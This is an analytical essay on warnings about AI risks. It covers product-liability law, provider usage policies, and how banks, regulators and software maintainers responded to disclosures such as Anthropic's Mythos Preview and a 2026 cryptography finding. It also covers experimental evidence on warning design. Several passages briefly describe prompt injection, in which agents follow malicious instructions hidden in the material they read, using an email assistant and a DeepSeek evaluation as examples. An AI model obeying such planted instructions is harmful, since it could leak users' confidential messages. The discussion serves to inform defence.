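American companies also write warnings because they fear lawsuits. In a failure-to-warn claim, an injured person argues that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and didn't warn about it adequately. The person also has to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. This is difficult because nobody can observe how the person would have responded to a warning they never got.

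Some state courts solve this problem by presuming that the person would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted this "heeding presumption" in *Coffman v. Keene*, a 1993 asbestos case, and admitted that it rested more on public policy than on evidence about behaviour. It plainly overstates how often people follow warnings, given how many ignore them in experiments. But it makes omitting a warning riskier for a manufacturer.

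A similar assumption can protect manufacturers that do provide a warning. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, lets a seller who has given an adequate warning assume that people will read and follow it. But under its 1998 successor, a company that could reasonably have removed a danger by design cannot substitute a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. This is close to the safety engineers' hierarchy, which puts warnings last.

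Makers don't always have to warn the person who could get hurt. A drug company can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor, whom courts call a learned intermediary, because the doctor knows the patient and decides what to prescribe. Courts apply related rules to industrial suppliers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further down the supply chain, but only if that reliance is reasonable.

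These rules were developed for drugs and physical products, so it is uncertain how far courts will apply them to AI models. If courts do apply them, Anthropic might argue that it had warned the small firm about prompt injection in its system card and could rely on the firm to warn the law practice. The practice could reply that this reliance was unreasonable, because few people read a document of more than 200 pages and developers routinely drop the terms that come with a model.

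Research on unread warnings could also help a provider. If the practice complained that the card contained no directions, the provider could answer that the firm would never have read them, so including them would have changed nothing. The provider would find it awkward to combine this argument with one that assumes the firm reads carefully.

### Do these texts mainly shift the blame?

Critics suspect that companies write such texts to protect themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, told clients that the tools would keep answering such questions as before, and called the change essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for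 Doling Out Legal Advice* says Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use disclaimers to shift the burden of liability.

The GPT Store audit gives this objection some support. OpenAI prohibited academic dishonesty, but its own models would write a student's essay when asked. A provider that forbids a use its model readily supports shifts responsibility to its customers without reducing the danger. Such wording sometimes brings a legal benefit too. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* mentions an obligation in the Act that doesn't apply if the original provider expressly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

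Moving liability can change behaviour, because whoever expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. Baker Donelson's alert also set out practical next steps for organisations that deploy AI. A manager who never opened OpenAI's policy could learn about it from a lawyer and then tell the engineers to add an approval step. An insurer could have the same effect by asking whether a professional checks the AI's advice and charging more if nobody does.

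An invented example shows when this would work. Suppose the law practice sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters of advice a year, and one in 1,000 contains an error that costs a client $20,000. These ten errors cost clients $200,000 a year. A lawyer can check each letter for $10 and would catch 80% of the errors, so checking every letter costs $100,000 and prevents $160,000 of harm.

If the practice has to compensate every client, it will save $60,000 by checking. But if only one client in ten makes a successful claim, checking saves the practice $16,000 in compensation and leaves it $84,000 worse off. The practice would break even if it expected to pay for about 63% of the errors. A clause that shifts liability will therefore have little effect if injured people rarely sue, although lawyers who give careless advice also risk their reputations and licences.

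It also matters who can prevent the harm. The law practice is in a good position to check its own advice, so it is sensible to make it pay for bad advice. It can do much less about a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. If contracts made the practice pay for every prompt injection, Anthropic and the small firm would have less reason to fix a problem they understand better than the practice does. Pepper made a similar complaint that reliance on warnings led manufacturers to neglect safer designs.

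The latest wording of OpenAI's usage policy at least addresses people who can act on it. The 2025 version prohibited the "provision" of tailored advice, which left it unclear whether a tenant asking ChatGPT about their own lease was breaking the rules. If so, the tenant could have complied only by not asking. The version in force since November 2026 prohibits building or offering tools that give such advice to others without a professional's involvement. Developers can comply with that by changing their products.

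## Who changes course when a dangerous capability is disclosed?

The clearest responses have come from people who knew more than the public did. Companies that discovered a dangerous capability changed their own plans, and so did some of the officials and firms they briefed privately or gave access to the model. There is little evidence that a published disclosure by itself changes how ordinary deployers use AI, and no good evidence on whether it attracts criminals.

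### Four routes and a risk

A capability disclosure can reduce harm by four routes:

- Deployers may use the model differently, for example by giving an agent fewer tools.
- People who have never used the model may defend themselves against those who will.
- Regulators, insurers and journalists may put pressure on companies.
- The company that makes the disclosure may add safeguards or hold the model back, because it has to describe the danger in public.

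The same disclosure may also do harm by telling criminals what has become possible.

A disclosure can affect deployers who never read it. Even if nobody at the law practice with the email assistant reads about a dangerous new model, the insurer might ask how quickly the practice installs updates.

The policy scholars Fung, Graham and Weil studied transparency rules in fields from finance to food for their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They describe a cycle in which readers use the disclosed information to make decisions, and disclosers then notice those decisions and change what they do. The cycle works best when the information fits into decisions that both sides already make.

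Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman argued in a 2014 review that those who disclose information often respond to the disclosure more than those who read it. A company may overestimate how closely the public is watching, or may not want to publish an embarrassing number. When the US began requiring food makers to list trans fats on labels, many changed their recipes, which also helped shoppers who never read a label.

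### What restaurant grades did

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study seemed to show every step of the cycle, and it became a standard argument for disclosure.

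Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the health result in 2019 with more data and found no evidence that grading had reduced illness once they accounted for a salmonella outbreak. The outbreak had raised illness in Southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The higher scores are also ambiguous, because an inspector may be reluctant to give a restaurant 89 points when 90 earns an A.

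Restaurant grades probably changed how restaurants and inspectors behaved, but may not have made anyone safer, even though they had big advantages over a capability disclosure. A diner sees the grade at the door, can compare it with the one next door, and can walk there in a minute.

A restaurant also loses customers when it gets a bad grade, whereas an AI company may gain them from news of a dangerous capability. If readers reward companies for dangerous capabilities, the cycle that Fung and colleagues describe could push a company to publicise those capabilities more prominently without making its models any safer.

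### Claude Mythos Preview, April to October 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Most likely trigger |
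|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withheld the model from the public | Its own tests |
| 7 April | US officials met the heads of large banks | The capability, discussed behind closed doors |
| By 13 April | Several large banks were testing the model | Access, and encouragement from officials |
| May | British authorities listed steps for financial firms | The capability, under existing rules |
| By 22 May | Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws | Access to the model |
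| June | Published serious flaws reached about 1,500 in a month | Largely access to AI models |
| By October | Companies had changed how they handle flaws, but unevenly | Impossible to separate |

Most deployers had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could not respond to the disclosure by using it more cautiously. Among organisations that could get access, the disclosure seems to have increased demand. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) names Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among the banks testing it internally. The banks sensibly wanted to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did, but the episode fits the old finding that warnings on bug killer made people think it worked better.

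The banks had also heard about the danger from their regulators. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes an urgent closed-door meeting on the day of the announcement, called by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell. Five bank chiefs attended, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. When S&P Global (2026) reported a month later that the model was forcing banks to tighten their defences, the banks were responding to their regulators as well as to Anthropic. We can't tell from this what a bank would have done after only reading the announcement.

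Regulators elsewhere moved within days. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks the same week, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting that would include insurers. In May, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster and control the outside software they rely on. They said the statement added no new expectations, but it is more persuasive than a system card because the regulator can fine firms.

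There is little evidence about insurers. The British authorities told firms to consider whether they had appropriate cover, but that doesn't mean insurers changed their prices or conditions.

### Finding flaws is not fixing them

Software maintainers had the most measurable response. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own systems. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

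These results depended on access to the model. A company that only read the announcement would have learned that its software probably contained hidden flaws, but not where they were. Anthropic says the project also prompted many outsiders to search their code with publicly available models. That would be an effect of publicity, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did so and has an interest in claiming it.

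The effect shows up in the public catalogue where researchers and companies list known security flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious entries from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos was announced.

The number of disclosed flaws was already rising. Computer Weekly reports an estimate by Action1, which sells patching software, that it rose by 92% in 2025. At that rate, a monthly count would grow by about 40% in six months, far less than the jump to 3.5 times. The two sources count different things, but the earlier trend is unlikely to explain most of the jump.

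The timing suggests that the model mattered more than the announcement. People who find a flaw customarily keep it private for up to 90 days to allow time for a repair. June fell within 90 days of the announcement, and Glasswing's partners had started searching before the announcement. Many of June's entries could therefore have appeared on the same dates even if Anthropic had told only its partners.

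Disclosed flaws can also go unfixed. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By its estimate, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers by 22 May, and they had patched 75 (14%).

The security expert Bruce Schneier found this number suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Mozilla's figures are some evidence that Mythos is better, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. On patching, Anthropic replies that the 90 days had mostly not run out and that it may have missed some quiet repairs. Both explanations are reasonable, and a count from the autumn would be a much better test.

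Anthropic's third explanation, that maintainers lack time, is more worrying. Maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. A maintainer who wants to act on an accurate, specific warning may still not have time, and sending more warnings won't help a volunteer who already has a backlog of good ones.

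Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That figure isn't comparable with the 75, because these flaws were not necessarily serious. These customers also had paid staff, permission to change the code, and a tool that proposed repairs.

### Emergency or new habit?

If other models soon gain the same abilities, a company's permanent changes to its routine, such as halving the time it takes to install updates, matter more than emergency measures, such as scanning all its software once in April.

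Software makers show some signs of new routines. In its May update, Anthropic said that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing. More patches, however, mean more work for customers. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) describes many businesses mobilising immediately in April, followed by widespread but very uneven changes across the industry by October. This account is based on the judgement of security experts and firms that sell security services, not on measurement.

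Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, reports on a survey from the same month that seems bleaker. Chainguard, a security vendor, questioned 1,300 security leaders. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 66% of respondents admitted knowingly leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue below $250 million (The IT Nerd, *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, 2026).

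That gap could appear even if big companies are no more careless than small ones. Suppose every team in every company has a 10% chance of leaving a serious flaw unpatched (an invented figure). A company with three teams then has a 27% chance of at least one lapse, and a company with ten teams has a 65% chance. The survey also has no figure from before April, so it can't show whether Mythos changed anything. It does suggest that these companies already know about the danger. The larger ones blamed disruption to operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), and a better-written disclosure wouldn't remove either obstacle.

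### A week of warnings about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Two announcements earlier that week were easy to confuse. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum encryption. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster, because AI companies had found problems with methods in current use. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that post-quantum encryption was broken too.

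People learned about the discovery in different ways, and their responses differed accordingly.

| Who | How they learned of it | What they had done by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Found the weaknesses | Moved their own switch from several years out to the first half of 2027 |
| US security agencies | The companies told them privately | Urged sensitive networks to speed up at once |
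| Cloudflare | A private briefing | Joined seven other companies in backing the NSA |
| Britain's cyber agency | Classified channels | Confirmed the discovery and kept its 2030 deadline |
| Investors | Public statements and rumour | Sold cryptocurrencies and bought cybersecurity shares |
| Everybody else | Public statements | Too early to measure |

Private reports from the companies caused the official warnings. The joint statement cannot have caused them, since it came three days later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that his company had been briefed on something and that it was a big deal. Prince told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of cryptographic methods that protect most websites.

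But private information did not lead everyone to the same decision. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but its tone has changed. The officer said that some people had treated the timetable as optional and that it wasn't, and the NCSC called for urgent action in line with its existing dates.

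The American response also built on older plans. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies cite a June 2026 executive order on the same transition. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the new advisory came just before a 1 January deadline. If an agency switches early next year, that deadline will be part of the reason, but it will be hard to say how much it contributed.

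The public text gave organisations without a briefing clear enough directions but no clear account of the hazard. The agencies told sensitive networks to hurry, yet saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, which left everyone else with little information.

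Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that specialists saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to switch quickly. That is good advice whichever algorithm turns out to be weak, so a business could act on it without the details. But it might have needed the details to make switching a priority, because a manager with many other jobs to do would want to know how likely the danger is and when it might arrive.

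The public warnings moved markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Bitcoin plunging and cybersecurity shares soaring as investors tried to interpret them. Rumours that AI was about to solve a famous problem in mathematics had already unsettled people, so the official warnings weren't the only cause. A US official eventually assured the public that bank accounts were safe and that nobody needed to hoard food. The speed of the market reaction is very weak evidence of how quickly companies will change their encryption, since that takes years and selling Bitcoin takes seconds.

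Most people will not have to respond, because a few companies that run browsers, phones and networks make the switch to post-quantum encryption for them. These companies play the same role as the hosting platform in the 1,000-team example, on a much larger scale. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses this encryption, according to the NCSC's technology officer, and anyone with automatic updates and reputable online services will get the remaining changes without having to act. The concern is systems that nobody updates automatically, such as a hospital's old equipment or a small supplier's custom software.

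### A warning about somebody else's model

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The evaluation is a useful contrast because deployers could easily act on it by picking another model.

Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. This finding is especially relevant to the firm with the email assistant. It concerns a weakness more than a dangerous capability, but it identifies a hazard, compares products and implies a remedy.

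It is much harder to tell whether deployers responded to the warning. The evaluators reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that growth preceded their report. No published comparison seems to isolate the report's effect on later downloads. Comparing September's downloads with October's would mislead, because DeepSeek released a new model and cut its prices at about the same time as the report. A better test would track DeepSeek's share of downloads among similar Chinese models, though it would miss the effect if the warning put people off all Chinese models.

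Official bans don't answer the question either, because the ones in Texas and Australia came months before the evaluation. Both barred DeepSeek from government devices in January and February 2025, mainly over worries about data security.

Readers also had a reason to discount this warning, because it came from the American government and criticised a Chinese competitor of American companies. The measurements may be sound, but a start-up choosing a cheap model could dismiss the report as political, and anyone who wanted to keep using DeepSeek had a strong motive to see it that way.

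### Does disclosure change the discloser?

Anthropic said in May that it had held Mythos Preview back because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the US president, gave the government a larger role, saying that Anthropic had agreed to wait until officials had "figured everything out", Bloomberg reported. Neither said that Anthropic held the model back because the public had reacted badly.

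Anthropic has kept to this approach since, selling Fable to the general public and Mythos only to vetted users. This lasting change in deployment protects people who have never heard of either model.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the cryptography discovery, also changed course. They brought forward their own switch, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping anyone attack common encryption.

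This doesn't clearly support Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, because a company that discovers a hole in its own encryption has every reason to fix it even if it tells nobody. To show that disclosure changed the company, we would need to know what it would have done in secret, and there is no comparison group of laboratories that stayed silent. Publication certainly adds a date that outsiders can check. In July 2027 customers will be able to ask whether the switch is complete, and either company would look foolish if it weren't.

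There is one better example of readers changing a discloser's behaviour. After maintainers complained that they could not keep up, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches into use. This is the cycle Fung and colleagues describe, in which readers respond and the discloser adjusts. It happened because a fairly small group of maintainers could write back to the company, which most readers of a system card can't or don't do.

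### Does it attract misuse?

Nobody appears to have measured whether announcing an AI capability attracts more criminals. The closest evidence concerns individual software flaws. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş studied flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them, and found that attacks on a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times after its disclosure.

Disclosing that a model can find flaws gives away much less than disclosing a particular flaw, because an attacker still needs a model that will find them. Even so, knowing that something is possible is valuable to researchers because it tells them which efforts won't be wasted. This is presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Their secrecy has limits, though. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance, which a hostile government can also read, tells operators to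 remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

Suppose attackers would discover a weakness in a company's encryption in 36 months, and the company would take 60 months to replace it, leaving the company exposed for 24 months. If a disclosure leads the company to finish in 30 months but also helps the attackers discover the weakness in 30, the company is never exposed. Another company that ignores the disclosure and still takes 60 months is exposed for 30 months instead of 24.

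Disclosure therefore helps those who act on it and can hurt those who don't. The real risk with encryption is somewhat worse than in the example, since the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can. A company that is slow to act is also exposing the messages it sends today, if their contents will still matter when somebody breaks the encryption. The NCSC's technology officer did not expect ordinary criminals to be able to break it, so a law practice probably has less to fear than a defence ministry, unless it has such a ministry as a client.

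## Which design features of a warning have measured effects?

People are more likely to act on a warning that appears where they make the choice, states exactly what to do and takes little effort to follow. A safe default can protect people who never read the warning. The evidence that shorter wording or pictures change behaviour is weaker. Researchers have tested few of these features on people who build with AI, so most advice for writers of model cards is inferred from studies of students, doctors and web users.

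Two meta-analyses compared design features. Argo and Main found that vivid features, such as colour and symbols, help a label attract attention. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* reports an r of 0.49 when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for the label, 0.33 for social influence and 0.12 for how often people had seen the label. For comparison, the average effect of safe-use labels on behaviour was 0.39.

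The figure for campaigns suggests that a model card may not do much alone, since providers seldom follow one up with training or direct messages. Repetition may have a positive figure despite habituation because people can look less at a warning each time it appears and still learn more from ten showings than from one. Products that get a campaign also differ in other ways from products that don't, so experiments that vary the warning itself are better evidence.

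### A label inside a computer

If developers read a model card at all, they usually do so some time before they write the code it applies to. Smith's experiment had a similar delay. Its 187 students looked at pages from a computer manual for either 15 seconds or five minutes, spent the next ten minutes choosing a laptop from advertisements, and then installed a memory chip without the manual.

Smith compared four groups of students. One group found no label inside the computer, one found a vague label with the text "Incorrect installation can damage your computer", one found a full label with illustrated instructions, and one found a blurred copy of the full label that looked official but was illegible. Smith counted how many of three steps each student followed: unplugging the computer, folding out a support foot, and wearing a wrist strap that prevents static damage.

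| Label inside the computer | Steps followed out of 3, after 15 seconds with the manual | Steps followed, after 5 minutes | Wore the strap, after 15 seconds | Wore the strap, after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.59 | 6% | 30% |
| Vague | 0.39 | 1.22 | 0% | 17% |
| Blurred | 0.56 | 1.85 | 7% | 26% |
| Full | 1.29 | 2.39 | 18% | 52% |

The full label added about 0.8 of a step whether students had studied the manual or barely seen it. Extra time with the manual added about 1.1 steps on average. Reading the system card carefully and getting a reminder in the code editor might therefore help a team more than either would alone.

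The vague label did no better than no label. It did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance. Vague warnings in model cards may be similarly ineffective, because "may generate harmful content" is about as informative as "can damage your computer".

Two of the three steps are weak measures of caution. Students had to unplug the machine to open its main cover, and the open cover rested on the support foot, so a student who skipped these steps may have been stuck rather than careless. The strap is a better measure because students could install the chip without wearing it. Overall, 35% wore it with the full label, 18% with no label and 9% with the vague label. The difference between the full and vague labels was statistically significant, but the difference between the full label and no label fell just short of significance.

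Students also had little reason to be careful with a machine so old that many doubted it worked. The full label differed from the vague one in its instructions, pictures and length, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Other studies support placing warnings close to the task. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment in which 98% of people noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. The evidence is much less clear about where a warning should go within a document. Some studies favour putting it before the instructions and others among them, so nobody yet knows whether the risks in a model card should go above the sample code or inside it.

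The cryptography library that warned programmers about weak methods is the best test of how a warning's placement affects software developers. Its warnings also identified the faulty line and supplied a replacement, so their success can't be attributed to placement alone.

### Hazard, consequence or remedy?

Many AI documents name a danger without giving a remedy. Of a warning's three parts, the remedy seems to have the most direct effect on what people do. People are more likely to follow the instruction "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room", according to research cited in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues). The second instruction leaves readers to work out what to do.

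Stating explicit consequences in a warning also helps, at least with perceptions. Wogalter and colleagues report that people who read a specific consequence, such as severe lung injury, perceive more danger and are more likely to intend to be careful. They also cite studies in which explicit warnings were associated with greater use of protective equipment.

Believing that a consequence is severe may not be enough to change behaviour, since someone who fears losing their savings can still fail to recognise a fake email. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) describes a study of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal information. In that study, how severe people thought the consequences would be did not predict how they behaved.

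A warning about stolen client messages might frighten the developers at a small firm with an email assistant, but "do not let an agent that reads outside email send messages without approval" gives them something to change. RiskRAG is the closest test on AI developers. Its more specific reports improved people's explanations but had no clear effect on which model they chose.

### What happened when Google rewrote a warning

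Browser companies can test a warning on thousands of people who don't know they are in an experiment, which makes their studies unusually useful. Four studies between 2008 and 2015 examined the effects of warning design, first in the laboratory and later during ordinary browsing.

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, and nearly all of them fell for at least one. The browser then showed some people an active warning that blocked the fake website, and 79% of them heeded it. Others saw a passive warning that they could ignore, and only one of them heeded it. The passive group was small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

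Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that people often ignore a warning even when it interrupts them. They showed 100 people the warnings that appear when a browser can't confirm that a connection is private. Between 55% and 100% of people ignored them, depending on the design and the website. The laboratory setting may partly explain this, because 40% of participants in another team's replication said it had influenced them.

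Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to real browser warnings on their own computers. Firefox users heeded nearly 70% of connection warnings, while Chrome users heeded only about 30%. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, they heeded 44%. By that measure, design accounted for about 14 of the 40 percentage points between the browsers, and differences between their users could have contributed to the rest.

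Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning to help people understand the danger and, if that failed, at least to get them to turn back. Understanding meant knowing that the attacker is somewhere on the network and does not run the website, that the data on that website is at risk, and that some warnings are false alarms.

In one study, researchers cut the main text of a browser warning from about 70 words to 17 and removed the technical terms. By a standard formula, its reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They collected 7,537 survey responses about the new text and that of four existing browser warnings. Respondents understood the source of the threat slightly better with the new text, but comprehension was low for every version.

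The visual changes were much more successful. The button for leaving the page became bright blue, and the option to continue became a grey text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design, meaning the layout promotes one choice even to people who don't read the text.

| Warning shown in Chrome | Times shown | Share heeded |
|---|---|---|
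| Old design | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| Intermediate design | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| Final redesign | 4,644 | 58.3% |

Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* calls the intermediate version a failed new design. That version seems to have had the new wording without the visual cues, since Felt presented the result under the line "Opinionated design works where text fails". Its gain of 1.2 percentage points over the old design is small enough to be chance. The final redesign gained 27 points, equivalent to an r of about 0.28. After Google released it to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

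In the same presentation, Felt graded each design on how clear its instruction was. The old warning got a B and the successful one only a C, perhaps because the old text told people not to proceed, while the new design relied on the button to convey that. The buttons therefore seem to have influenced people more than the written instruction did.

Getting people to comply with a warning they don't understand is useful only when its advice is nearly always right. Badly configured websites cause many false connection warnings, so some people who turned back must have been avoiding a harmless page. For this reason, Felt and colleagues would have preferred people to understand the warning, and treated compliance as the fallback.

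Developers need to understand a warning more than browser users do. Someone facing a browser warning has two choices, while a firm building an email assistant has to apply a warning to a product that the warning's author has never seen. A model card has no buttons, but a page where developers set an agent's permissions could make "read only" a bright button and put "read and send" behind a further menu. Nobody appears to have tested this design on AI developers.

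### Does a shorter document work better?

Chrome's experiment tested shortening a paragraph that was already in front of the reader. Shortening a whole document might help more, because it could affect whether people reach the warning at all. Felt and colleagues note that people often skip large blocks of text entirely because they look like hard work.

Car manuals are a fair comparison for system cards. In a survey that Smith cites, 59% of 365 people said they had read the manual for the car they drove most, and those readers said they had read about 53% of it. A warning on a random page would reach about 31% of the drivers, even if their answers are accurate.

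Length is also hard to separate from content. A short warning may leave out the remedy, and the full label in Smith's experiment was longer than the vague one that failed. Wogalter and colleagues recommend balancing completeness with brevity, and suggest leaving out anything the rest of the warning makes obvious. A system card could apply this advice by putting a one-page list of actions for developers before the 200 pages of test results. Applying the advice to system cards is a sensible inference, but no experiment has compared long and short ones.

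There is some direct evidence that a warning's layout affects readers. In a study of warnings about toxic shock syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, people found information faster in a bulleted list than in a paragraph. An older study found that outline formats also held attention longer and increased compliance. Turning a paragraph into a list takes almost no effort, so providers don't need much evidence to justify it.

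### A hard stop that worked too well

Besides interrupting people, designers can make the dangerous choice harder, or nearly impossible with a hard stop. According to Felt and colleagues, adding steps before a user can continue past a browser warning raises compliance by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated the steps are.

In a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a warning that could block drug orders. The warning covered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. When a clinician in one group ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order in nearly all cases. The other group followed the hospitals' usual practice.

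An alert was counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% of 148 in the other group. The difference is equivalent to an r of about 0.45, larger than the average for safe-use labels.

But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. Clinicians had responded as intended to 111 alerts, about 28 for each delay. We can't tell from the number of cancelled orders how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so we don't know whether it did more good than harm.

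A hard stop therefore needs a quick way to allow legitimate exceptions. If a provider let no agent both read and send mail, the small firm could not leak its client's messages that way, but the law practice might miss a court deadline while waiting for someone to lift the block. The provider could instead let agents send mail to addresses the practice had approved in advance. That would keep most of the protection, though an attacker who controlled one of those addresses could still receive leaked messages.

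Anthropic's experiment with coding agents comes closest to testing warnings that interrupt people who work with AI. Its prompts stopped the task but let testers continue with one keystroke, and few testers refused the dangerous command. The hospital trial suggests that a stronger block would have prevented more of those commands. It would also have stopped more legitimate work, unless the software could distinguish dangerous commands from legitimate ones.

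### Gloves, doors and other people

The effort required to comply is among the design features with the most consistent experimental evidence of an effect. In *Warning compliance* (McKenna, 1988), people doing a chemistry task read a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when doing so took more effort.

Wogalter and others found similar results outside the laboratory. A sign about a broken door had almost no effect unless another door was only a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased goggle use only when the goggles were right beside the courts.

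These results conflict with Argo and Main's finding that compliance was higher when precautions were more burdensome. The experiments are better evidence on this point because they changed the effort required while keeping the hazard the same.

For developers, supplying working code is the equivalent of putting goggles beside the court. A model card could include code for an email tool that asks for approval before sending, so that the safe version is also the quickest to build. But the code has to fit the developer's project. In the cryptography experiment, some programmers who tried to comply struggled with the suggested fix.

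McKenna also found that one other person's behaviour could raise or lower compliance, whether complying took a lot of effort or a little. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) describes three follow-up experiments. Compliance was higher when an actor in the room used the protective equipment and lower when the actor did not. A larger group influenced compliance in the same way, even when only a majority of its members behaved alike.

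Programmers often copy one another, so social influence might matter a lot in software. A popular template that includes an approval step could spread the precaution to people who never read about prompt injection. Influence can also discourage precautions. Anthropic's report that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off may have made switching them off seem normal. Both ideas are inferences from studies of people putting on gloves, and nobody has tested either on AI developers.

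### Pictures of diseased lungs

Most of the evidence on pictures in warnings comes from cigarette packs. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants in total, to compare picture warnings with text-only ones. The picture warnings did better on 12 of 17 outcomes.

| Outcome | Advantage of pictures, d | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
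| Attracting attention | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Negative emotion | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Intention to quit smoking | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Remembering the text | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Believing that harm is likely | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Avoiding irritation at the warning | −0.50 | −0.24 |

Pictures in smoking warnings got people's attention and made them feel worse about smoking, but did not help them remember the warning or make them think harm was more likely. The pictures also annoyed people, which could matter for a company warning its own customers.

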